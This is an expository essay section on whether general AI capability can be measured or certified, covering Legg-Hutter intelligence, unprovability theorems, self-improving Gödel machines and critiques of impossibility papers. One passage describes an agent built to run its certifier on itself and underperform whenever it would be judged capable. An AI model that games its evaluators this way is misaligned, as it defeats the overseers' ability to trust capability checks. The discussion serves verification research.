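IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it excels in one environment with a tiny weight and fails in nearly all the others. A simple learner that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation would score higher. The weights also make the score a poor indicator of how well an agent does practical work. If the shortest program that simulates a hospital had a million bits, perfect performance there would add only 2^(−1,000,000) to an agent's score.

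Nobody can calculate the score because no program can work out *K* in general. Confirming that a description is the shortest would require knowing what every shorter program does, and some of those programs run forever without giving any sign that they will. Legg and Hutter therefore present their formula as a definition, not a test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) also describes the formula as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

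### What a finite test can establish

An evaluator can still derive guaranteed limits on the score. Suppose the evaluator tests an agent in a finite set *T* of different environments and has a program of length ℓ(μ) for each. The shortest program for an environment can't be longer than a known one, so the environment's weight is at least 2^(−ℓ(μ)). The untested environments contribute at least zero. Therefore

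Υ(π) ≥ Σ 2^(−ℓ(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over *T* only.

The upper limit relies on a rule about programs. On the machines that Legg and Hutter use, no valid program is the beginning of another, which ensures that all the weights add up to at most 1. In each tested environment, the agent falls short of a perfect score by at least 2^(−ℓ(μ)) × (1 − *V*(π, μ)). Therefore

Υ(π) ≤ 1 − Σ 2^(−ℓ(μ)) × (1 − *V*(π, μ)).

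The upper limit minus the lower limit is 1 − Σ 2^(−ℓ(μ)). The agent's results cancel out, so the gap depends only on how much weight the tested environments are known to have.

Tests usually leave a very wide gap between the lowest and highest scores an agent could have. For example, if an agent earns 90% of the possible reward in each of 1,000 environments, all with known programs of 20 bits, the environments' combined known weight is 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.00095. These results establish only that the agent's score is between 0.00086 and 0.9999.

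These limits also assume that the evaluator knows each *V* exactly. If a test stops early, the lower limit includes only the rewards received so far, while the upper limit also includes all the rewards still available. If an environment is random, the evaluator has to estimate *V* from repeated runs, so the limits hold only at a stated confidence level.

Testing the simplest environments first narrows the gap fastest. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the measure because environments with a complexity of 100 or less determine almost the whole score, though nearly all environments are more complex. Even so, about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 bits might be programs for these simpler environments. This is far too many to run, and no general method can determine which are valid.

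### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which Legg and Hutter fix by choosing a reference machine. Switching to another machine changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of a program that translates between the two. This makes no difference when only the growth of complexity matters, but the Legg–Hutter measure uses complexity as an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

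*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an extreme example of this problem. It bases an environment's weight on all of its programs, not only the shortest. A single environment has 99.9% of the weight, and the agent's first action there determines whether it receives the maximum reward forever or nothing forever. An agent that happens to choose the right action scores above 0.999, whatever else it can or can't do. A one-question test would therefore put very tight limits on the score but reveal almost nothing about the agent.

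"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" proves that for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, has the highest possible score on the machine used to define it but can score close to zero on another.

Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would change the scores of highly intelligent agents only slightly. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify the most natural machine. An evaluator could accept only machines with a short translation to and from a trusted one, but would then have to justify trusting that one. Anyone who claims a score for an agent therefore has to name the reference machine in advance, just as they would have to name a task distribution for other capability claims.

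### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

To score well, an agent has to predict what its environment will do. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, removes the actions and rewards and asks how general a predictor can be. The predictor reads the first bits of an endless sequence and guesses the next bit. It learns the sequence if, after some point, all its guesses are right. It may use any amount of time, memory and data, but it must eventually produce each guess.

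A predictor can be much simpler than the sequences it learns. One that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever.

Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. One procedure for constructing such a sequence is to write down the opposite of the predictor's first guess, show it that bit, write down the opposite of its next guess, and so on. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 at first and then always repeats the last bit it saw, the procedure produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The predictor is wrong every time, though most people would see the pattern at once. Random guesses don't help much, because the procedure can write down whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess.

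*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) attributes an early version of this argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal formal method of learning from experience. The argument applies to every method that a computer can carry out. One method that no computer can carry out combines the weighted predictions of all computable theories. It eventually predicts every computable sequence, but still fails on a sequence that is not computable.

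*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) quotes another of Putnam's conclusions, that anyone can improve on a given learning machine but nobody can build the best one. One can improve a predictor by adding a check for the sequence that defeats it. The new predictor continues that sequence as long as the bits so far match it, and otherwise uses the old predictor's guess. It learns everything the old predictor learned and one sequence more, but the procedure that produced the defeating sequence can also produce one that defeats the new predictor.

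### General predictors must be complex

A more realistic goal is to learn every sequence with a complexity of at most *n* bits. Legg proves that a predictor with this ability must itself have a complexity of about *n* or more.

The proof uses the fact that a program for the defeating sequence needs only the predictor's own program and a few instructions for reversing its guesses. If those instructions take *c* bits, the defeating sequence has complexity at most *K*(*p*) + *c*, where *K*(*p*) is the complexity of the predictor. But if the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, any sequence that defeats it must have complexity above *n*. Therefore *K*(*p*) + *c* > *n*, so *K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*. For example, if *c* is 100 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits must itself have complexity above 9,900 bits.

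Legg also shows that a predictor with this ability exists and doesn't need to be much more complex than *n*. It stores *h*, the number of programs of up to *n* bits that go on printing forever. To guess the next bit, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until *h* of them have printed past the bits seen so far. It then picks one whose output matches those bits and copies its next bit. After enough data, only programs that print the right sequence still match. For *n* = 1,000, storing *h* takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length.

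Without *h*, the predictor could wait forever, because some programs print a few bits and then keep running but never print another. No general method can find *h*, so Legg's proof shows that such a predictor exists but not how to write it down.

### The unprovability theorem

Legg proves that for any given formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, there is a threshold for *n* above which no predictor can be proved in that system to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, even though some do.

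The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's theorem that some true statements have no proof.

1. Choose a number *n* and write a program that goes through every possible proof in the system, one after another.
2. The program stops at the first proof that some predictor *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, and prints *p*.
3. This search program is short. It contains the axioms and rules, some code for listing proofs, and the number *n*, which takes about 18 bits for 1,000 and 30 bits for one million.
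4. The search program is a description of *p*, so *p* has low complexity.
5. But a predictor with this ability must have a complexity of more than *n* − *c*, which is a contradiction once *n* is large enough. The search therefore never finds such a proof.

For illustration, if the axioms, rules and search code took 900 bits and *c* was 100, the contradiction would appear at about *n* = 1,020. Legg estimates that the real threshold is of order 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, but does not show a calculation. A 1,000-bit program is only as long as 125 typed characters, so if the estimate is right, the unprovable claims include claims about sequences that very short programs can produce.

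Legg's theorem is stronger in one respect than Rice's theorem. Rice's theorem rules out only a single method for deciding such questions about all programs, so a proof about one particular program could still exist. Legg's theorem rules out every such proof above the threshold.

#### Consistency is not enough

Legg states the theorem for any consistent formal system, meaning one that never proves both a statement and its negation. The last step of the proof needs the stronger condition that the system proves only true statements about predictors, because that step assumes *p* has the ability the system proved it has.

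A consistent system can prove false statements. Gödel showed that ordinary arithmetic, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" produces no contradiction. A system like this might prove that a simple predictor is extremely general when it isn't. The search would then stop at a false claim, and *p*'s low complexity would not lead to a contradiction.

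*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) repeats the theorem and the estimate of 1,000, and again assumes only that the formal system is consistent. A consistent system can still prove false claims, but this gap matters little for certificates, since nobody should accept a certificate from a system that proves false claims.

#### Adding an axiom

A stronger formal system has a higher threshold. If we add an axiom giving the correct value of *h* for *n* = 10,000, the new system can prove that the predictor containing *h* learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the search program now has to include the new axiom, which is about 10,000 bits long.

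The verifier could easily check the proof but couldn't confirm the axiom. Running the programs can't settle how many of them print forever, because one that has printed nothing for a year may still print another bit. The verifier would have to trust whoever supplied the number, and a certificate is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

### Which sequences cause the problem

Legg also shows in the same paper that the barrier comes from sequences that take extremely long to compute. He describes a simple predictor that learns every sequence for which some program prints the first *n* bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once *n* is large enough.

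After seeing *n* bits, this predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It discards those that disagree with the bits so far or run too slowly, and copies the next bit from the first program left on the list. Eventually the first program left prints the right sequence within the step limit, and every later prediction is correct. The predictor works without being given *h*, because it stops each program at the step limit.

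The limit of 2ⁿ steps is very high. A computer that had performed 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 2¹¹⁸ steps by now. It could not yet have printed the first 119 bits of a sequence that needs more than 2¹¹⁹ steps to get that far. The limit can also be raised to 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, or to any other computable function. *Algorithmic Pseudorandomness in Quantum Setups* (2014) similarly observes that one predictor is enough for all sequences within any fixed computable limit on time or memory.

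Legg's argument that this predictor works is only a few lines long, so a very general predictor can have a short certificate if the claim covers only sequences that are feasible to compute. But the predictor is useless in practice. After seeing 20 bits, it takes up to 4.4 trillion steps to guess the next one. After 50 bits, it takes up to 5 × 10³⁰ steps, or about 160,000 years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. It also can't be relied on to learn a sequence whose shortest program is 200 bits long until it has seen at least 200 bits of the sequence.

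A useful predictor also has to be fast, which makes the sequence that defeats it fast to compute. Reversing a guess takes almost no computation, so if a predictor takes a second per guess, a computer can produce the defeating sequence at about one bit a second. However, this sequence is built to defeat that one predictor and may never come up in ordinary use.

Legg suggests restricting both the sequences and the predictors, and measuring how quickly a predictor learns, but warns that this makes the mathematics much harder. The theorem applies only to predictors that learn every sequence in a class, so it does not cover the statistical certificates described earlier, which concern average performance on a stated distribution of tasks.

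Legg extends the conclusions to agents that act for rewards, because they also have to make predictions, and argues that people cannot discover extremely powerful agents through mathematics. A safer conclusion is that nobody could prove such an agent fully general. Developers could still find one by training and testing many candidates.

### A machine that improves itself by proof

A developer may need to prove only a much weaker claim than full generality, such as that a new version of a system is better than the old one. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is useful.

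The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a routine that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program's own code, known facts about its environment, and a utility function that gives the value of each outcome. The proof search looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now has a higher expected utility than leaving the program unchanged. When the search finds such a pair, the program switches to the new code.

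If the machine leaves its program unchanged, it can keep searching for a better rewrite. If waiting for one were worth more than switching now, the proof would fail. Schmidhuber therefore calls each accepted change globally optimal, though only relative to the axioms and available resources.

The Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, either because no proof exists or because finding one would take too long. Schmidhuber isn't worried about the unprovable improvements because, he argues, humans can't do much about them either. But people constantly adopt changes they can't prove useful, by trying them and keeping the ones that seem to work.

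An improvement to one system can be far easier to prove than full generality, so Legg's threshold is a smaller practical obstacle than writing axioms that describe the environment and the value of each outcome. For a coding agent, these axioms would have to cover how a language model responds to a new tool and how much a maintainer would like the resulting code.

### A machine that improves itself by testing

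*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proofs with benchmark tests. It argues that most changes cannot, in practice, be proved beneficial. For example, an extra testing tool might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how each agent's model was trained.

The system starts with a single coding agent that has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent analyses its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The system then tests the copy on coding tasks. The language model behind the agents stays the same, so the changes affect only the software around it.

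The copy enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it doesn't outperform its parent, because a version that scores badly may lead to a better one later. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench Verified scored lower than their own parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent scored 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents with other language models and on whichever of the two benchmarks had not guided their development.

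| Benchmark | What changed | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Nothing | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Model replaced by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Model replaced by o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Nothing | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Agent developed on SWE-bench Verified | 14.2% | 28.9% |

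The gains with other models and on the other benchmark are good evidence that the agents had not merely adapted to the tasks used to select them. Many of the new features are also useful for programming in general. The agents learned to replace a short piece of text instead of rewriting a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

Choosing the best of many agents by their scores on a small test still exaggerates the winner's ability. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during development, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent, which nobody had selected for its score, got 14.0% on the 50 tasks and 14.2% on the full benchmark. Selection would produce a drop like the best agent's, though part of it could be because the 50 tasks were unusually easy for that agent. Zhang and colleagues also describe all the tasks in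 SWE-bench Verified as solvable, but OpenAI's later audit found many with unfair tests.

The system also relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding benchmarks gets better at modifying itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. That version's progress soon slowed, and it finished behind the full system on both benchmarks. This supports the assumption for these experiments, but a single run on SWE-bench Verified takes about two weeks and is expensive.

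Later systems change what the tests measure and what the agents can modify. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive all of an agent's descendants are together, since a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications.

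## Undecidability and other impossibility claims about certifying AGI

Legg's theorem covers only predictors that must learn every sequence up to some high complexity. Several papers claim much more broadly that nobody can certify artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can do any intellectual work people can do. Most of them rely on a theorem about computer programs that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem is correct, but it rules out less than these papers suggest.

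### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has that behaviour. The theorem doesn't apply to features of the code itself, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

The following program shows why ability is hard to judge in general.

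```
solve(task):
    n = 4
    while n is the sum of two primes:
        n = n + 2
    return expert_answer(task)
```

Here `expert_answer` is a program that does excellent work. The loop before it tries 4, 6, 8 and so on, and ends only if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, `solve` never answers anything; otherwise, it eventually does excellent work. A procedure that could determine whether `solve` is capable would therefore settle the conjecture.

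Any other program could replace the loop, and `solve` would be capable only if that program stopped. A procedure that judged every program's ability could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates Turing's proof with a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. One author looks up the entry for her own book and does the opposite, so the entry is wrong either way. A program can likewise do the opposite of what any procedure predicts about whether it will stop.

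| Goal | Does Rice's theorem rule it out? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge every program correctly | Yes | A tester that takes any program and always returns the right verdict |
| Certify some programs and abstain on the rest | No | A checker that accepts programs with a valid proof attached and answers "don't know" to all others |
| Prove a claim about one program | No | A proof that a particular sorting program always sorts correctly |

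A regulator needs evidence only about the systems that developers submit, not about every possible program, and it can refuse systems that come without evidence. Melo and colleagues similarly argue that the theorem is an obstacle only for arbitrary systems, and that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties.

A property can be undecidable even when every program that has it can be proved to have it. For example, if a program stops, the record of its run proves that it stops. Turing's theorem rules out an equally general way to recognise the programs that never stop.

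### AGI relative to a task distribution

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) proposes a formal definition of AGI and argues that no computable procedure can certify it. An agent counts as an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a task distribution, a performance measure and a budget for computing, memory, time and tools. It must also meet nine conditions. The most basic is breadth, meaning that the agent reaches a set score on at least a share 1 − δ of tasks drawn from the distribution. If δ is 5%, the agent may fail up to one task in 20. Other conditions require it to learn quickly, combine skills, use tools and accurately estimate its own chances of success.

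Majumdar concludes that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until someone names a distribution of tasks. This is right for claims about average performance, but worst-case claims are an exception, which follows from Majumdar's Theorem 6.4. For a finite family of tasks, an agent's lowest possible average score over all distributions equals its score on its worst task. A program that correctly multiplies every pair of 30-digit numbers therefore scores 100% under any distribution of such pairs. Majumdar sets worst-case claims aside because adding a single impossible task would defeat them, which is reasonable for a general assistant but not for a multiplier.

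#### How small a change matters

Majumdar's Theorem 6.2 is meant to show that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop an agent from being an AGI. But the proof adds a task the agent fails and gives it a weight greater than δ, which is not arbitrarily small. Suppose δ, the acceptable failure rate, is 5% and the agent currently fails 2% of tasks. Giving the new task a weight of 3% raises the failure rate to 4.94%, which is still acceptable. The weight has to be about 3.1% to push the failure rate above 5%. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the agent's failure rate was already at the limit.

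The same arithmetic shows that a certificate for one distribution also limits the failure rate on nearby ones. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of tasks. Moving to a distribution at distance η can raise the failure rate by at most η, so a certificate for a failure rate of at most 2% also guarantees at most 5% on every distribution within three percentage points. However, it is hard to know whether next year's requests will stay that close.

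#### Two faulty proofs

Theorem 6.5 concerns robustness to changes such as rewording. An agent is robust if its performance falls by no more than a set amount on at least a fraction 1 − δ of tasks. According to the theorem, an agent is not robust if some permitted change has any probability above zero of lowering performance by more than that amount. But if δ is 5% and rewording causes such a fall on 1% of tasks, the agent stays within the limit on 99%, more than the required 95%, and is still robust. The proof's last step assumes that 1 is no greater than 1 − δ, which is true only when δ is zero. The theorem therefore holds only for definitions of robustness that allow no exceptions.

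Theorem 6.6 is meant to show that any rule for deciding from a finite sample of tasks whether an agent is an AGI has at least a 50% chance of error in the worst case. The proof compares a clean distribution, on which the agent always succeeds, with a mixed one that gives a failing task a fixed weight greater than δ. But a large sample does distinguish these two distributions. If the failing task has a weight of 10%, an evaluator who draws 44 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing it under the mixed distribution and will never see it under the clean one.

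A weaker version of the theorem still holds. Suppose an agent fails exactly 5% of tasks under one distribution and 5.1% under another. Only the 5% rate meets the breadth condition, but an evaluator would need about 520,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of the right verdict in each case. Smaller gaps require even larger samples, so no fixed sample size is enough for every case. Evaluators can avoid this problem by requiring a margin between the claimed rate and the true one, as in the earlier example of certifying an 80% success rate for a system that fixes 85% of bugs.

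Majumdar also misreads Theorem 6.3, a sound result about agents that learn from practice tasks. The theorem limits the average gap between an agent's score on those tasks and its score on new ones. If the agent retains at most 100 bits of information about 10,000 practice tasks, the average gap is at most 12 percentage points. Retaining less lowers the limit, so the practice score becomes a better guide to new tasks. Majumdar concludes the opposite, that practice scores are poor evidence when an agent retains little.

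#### Agents with a budget

Majumdar's main impossibility result, Theorem 7.1, applies Rice's theorem to agents that stay within the budget. But Rice's theorem is about all programs, and its proof depends on including those that run forever. If `solve` has a one-hour limit, a verifier can judge it by running it for an hour and seeing whether it answers, without having to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

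More generally, suppose that every agent must stop within a time limit, that tasks have a maximum length, and that a program can do the scoring. A verifier could then simulate the agent on every task, including every outcome of its random choices, and add up the probabilities of success to get the exact success rate. If tasks had no maximum length, the verifier could still estimate the rate to within any chosen margin by ignoring tasks above a length chosen to make their total probability small enough.

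The obstacle is the amount of computation required. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, far too many to check one by one. Shortcuts exist for some systems, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) lists recent results showing that no shortcut is likely to work for all of them. Checking even simple properties is NP-complete for a common type of neural network. For one simplified type of transformer it is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. As Großmann points out, these are worst-case results, so particular systems may still be easy to check. For example, Gross and colleagues produced proofs about transformers that find the largest of four numbers.

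A limited version of the impossibility result holds for bounded agents. Suppose a certifier always finishes within a minute, and agents have an hour per task. Someone could build an agent that first runs the certifier on its own code, then refuses the task if the verdict is "capable" and does the work well otherwise. Either verdict is wrong, so the certifier must sometimes make a mistake or abstain. This trick fails against a certifier that takes a day, because the agent runs out of time before it learns the verdict.

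Majumdar infers that an AI cannot base its self-improvement on certifying that it, or its successor, is an AGI. This would be a problem for an agent that had to judge every possible successor correctly within its own resource limits, but not for a Gödel machine, which only has to prove that each change it adopts is useful and can ignore the others.

### Rare failures

Random tests can easily miss a rare failure, as in the earlier example of cars that meet snow on one test drive in 10,000. Even an agent that fails more often, on 0.1% of tasks, has a probability of 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, of passing 300 random tasks without a failure.

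At a million requests a day, a 0.1% failure rate means a thousand failures daily. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that, for a safety claim, a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. One reason is that the failures may be concentrated. If a medical assistant fails on every question about doses for newborn babies, a neonatal ward will get only wrong answers to those questions, however high the overall score. An attacker can also look for such a weak spot and send only requests that hit it.

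### A system that is never wrong

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once, under very strict definitions of these properties.

- An accurate system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate. They may have a proof, test results or no good reason at all.
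- A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

In the preprint, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the same properties have the more dramatic names "safe", "trusted" and "AGI".

#### The self-referring program

Let A be an AI system that reads a program and answers "stops", "doesn't stop" or "don't know". In the simplest case, A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan build a program G that runs A on G's own code. (A standard programming technique gives a program access to its own code.)

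```
G:
    if A(G) is "stops":
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        return 0
```

1. If A answers "stops", G loops forever, so A is wrong.
2. If A answers "doesn't stop", G returns 0 and stops, so A is wrong again.
3. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know".
4. G then returns 0 and stops.

People who trust A can follow these steps and prove that G stops. A can never give that answer, so it does not have human-level reasoning as defined.

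The full proof also covers systems that may run forever or answer at random. In that version, G receives another program and a supposed record of A's work on it, and checks that each step of the record is valid instead of running A. The record is finite, so this check always finishes. If the record is valid and ends with the verdict that the other program always stops, G runs that program and returns a different output. If A ever reached this verdict about G, then G could be given its own code and that record, and its output would have to differ from itself.

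#### What the proof depends on

The people's proof depends on the assumption that A is accurate. If A is inaccurate and answers "stops", G runs forever and their conclusion is false. A cannot use the same assumption, even when it is true, because announcing the conclusion would change what G does. A different AI system could announce it without that effect.

The same problem can arise for people. Suppose Anna never says anything false, and someone asks her, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If she says "no", her answer is false because she has answered "no". "Yes" would also be false, because she would not have answered "no". She has to stay silent, and everyone who trusts her then knows that the correct answer is "no". Anna therefore falls short of human-level reasoning by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition. They do not argue that people generally reason better than machines, and they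 distinguish their theorem from J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose's disputed argument that people can see mathematical truths no machine can.

The result also depends heavily on requiring success on every problem. A could correctly analyse every program any company has ever written and still fail the definition because of G. If A only had to solve at least 99% of problems drawn from a stated distribution, G would matter only if the distribution gave it noticeable probability. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case result and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that self-referring problems may be less far-fetched for general-purpose systems, which might receive questions about programs that call them. Developers could teach A the answer to G, but the new version would have its own G, just as every improved predictor has a new sequence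 that defeats it.

Allowing some error does not remove the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems whose probability of answering "stops" must be within 0.25 of the program's real probability of stopping. They write a program that asks the system about itself many times to estimate how often the system answers "stops". The program almost certainly loops forever if the system answers "stops" more than half the time, and almost certainly stops if the system gives that answer less often. Any positive probability of answering "stops" is then too far from the program's real probability of stopping.

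A time limit doesn't remove this obstacle, although it did remove the one from Rice's theorem. In another version, A is asked whether a program stops within *T* steps, which anyone can settle by running it for *T* steps. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that stops only if A says it won't stop in time. People who trust A have a short proof that the program doesn't stop within *T* steps. But A must abstain unless it spends almost *T* steps on the question, because the program would make any quicker answer false. If *T* is 10¹⁸ and A performs a billion steps a second, A must run for about 32 years before it can safely give an answer that people can prove in a few lines.

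The theorem means that no system can be correctly certified both as never wrong and as able to solve everything people can provably solve. A developer who wants to certify that a system is never wrong has to accept that it will abstain on some problems.

### The regress of verifiers

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, reaches a similar conclusion without a self-referring program. Any proof needs a verifier, which may contain errors, so it needs a verifier too, and so on without end. In practice, the chain usually stops at a person, whose reasoning nobody can fully check. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. He concludes that people can only ever have probabilistic confidence in proofs, software or AI, and calls advanced AI "unverifiable".

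The regress rules out absolute certainty, but a certificate does not need it. Soundness allows a small stated chance of accepting a false claim, and Yampolskiy accepts that putting more resources into verification increases confidence.

The regress of who checks the checker also applies to everything equally. The computer that multiplies two factors of RSA-260 could be faulty, and so could the one that checks the computer. The regress therefore gives no reason to think that a hospital plan is harder to certify than a factorisation. The plan is harder to certify because there is no rule for recognising a good one.

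### The trilemma

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (June 2026) argues that no method of verifying an AGI can be sound, complete and fast. The paper is about safe behaviour, but the argument would also apply to capability. It relies on Rice's theorem for systems with unlimited inputs and on two further reasons for finite systems.

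Checking a single fixed system can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE, though Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search could do it in principle. This difficulty assumes that the verifier works alone. By Shamir's theorem, a verifier that can question a powerful prover can efficiently check claims about any problem in PSPACE.

Second, a safety guarantee might have to cover every finite system of some kind, whatever its size. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a general method but not individual proofs. For example, a one-line proof shows that every finite queue of people has a last person, however long the queue is.

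#### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita uses these limits to answer Melo and colleagues, who propose building systems that always stop so that people can check them. A check of one version of a system does not cover the next. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no procedure can correctly tell, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the system's next self-modification, and infers that lasting certificates are possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

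A single proof can still cover every future version of a program that rewrites itself. Imagine a program that keeps rewriting its method for factoring numbers, but can print an answer only after a fixed routine has multiplied the factors and confirmed that their product equals the original number. The program may learn to factor numbers it couldn't factor before. If it can't alter the routine, it will still never print a wrong factorisation, and a proof about the routine is enough to show this for all future versions. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting what a system may change can avoid the theorem, but notes that this rules out some self-improvement. In this example, the program gives up only the ability to change how it checks its answers.

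The paper also proves that for any fixed schedule of tests, some system passes all of them and fails elsewhere. The system in the proof answers the scheduled questions correctly and all others incorrectly, so building it requires knowing the schedule in advance. Drawing random questions after the developer has committed to a system prevents this. Random tests still cannot prove that a system never fails, and the paper requires that proof.

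Melo and colleagues describe a more general version of the factoring program's final check. A judge program examines each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a harmless default answer instead. Every output then satisfies the judge, provided that the system and the judge always finish. But this guarantee doesn't establish ability, since a system that always returned the default would satisfy it too. Melo and colleagues consider writing the judge the main practical difficulty. A judge for factoring needs only one multiplication, but a judge for a hospital plan would have to predict whether the nurses will stay.
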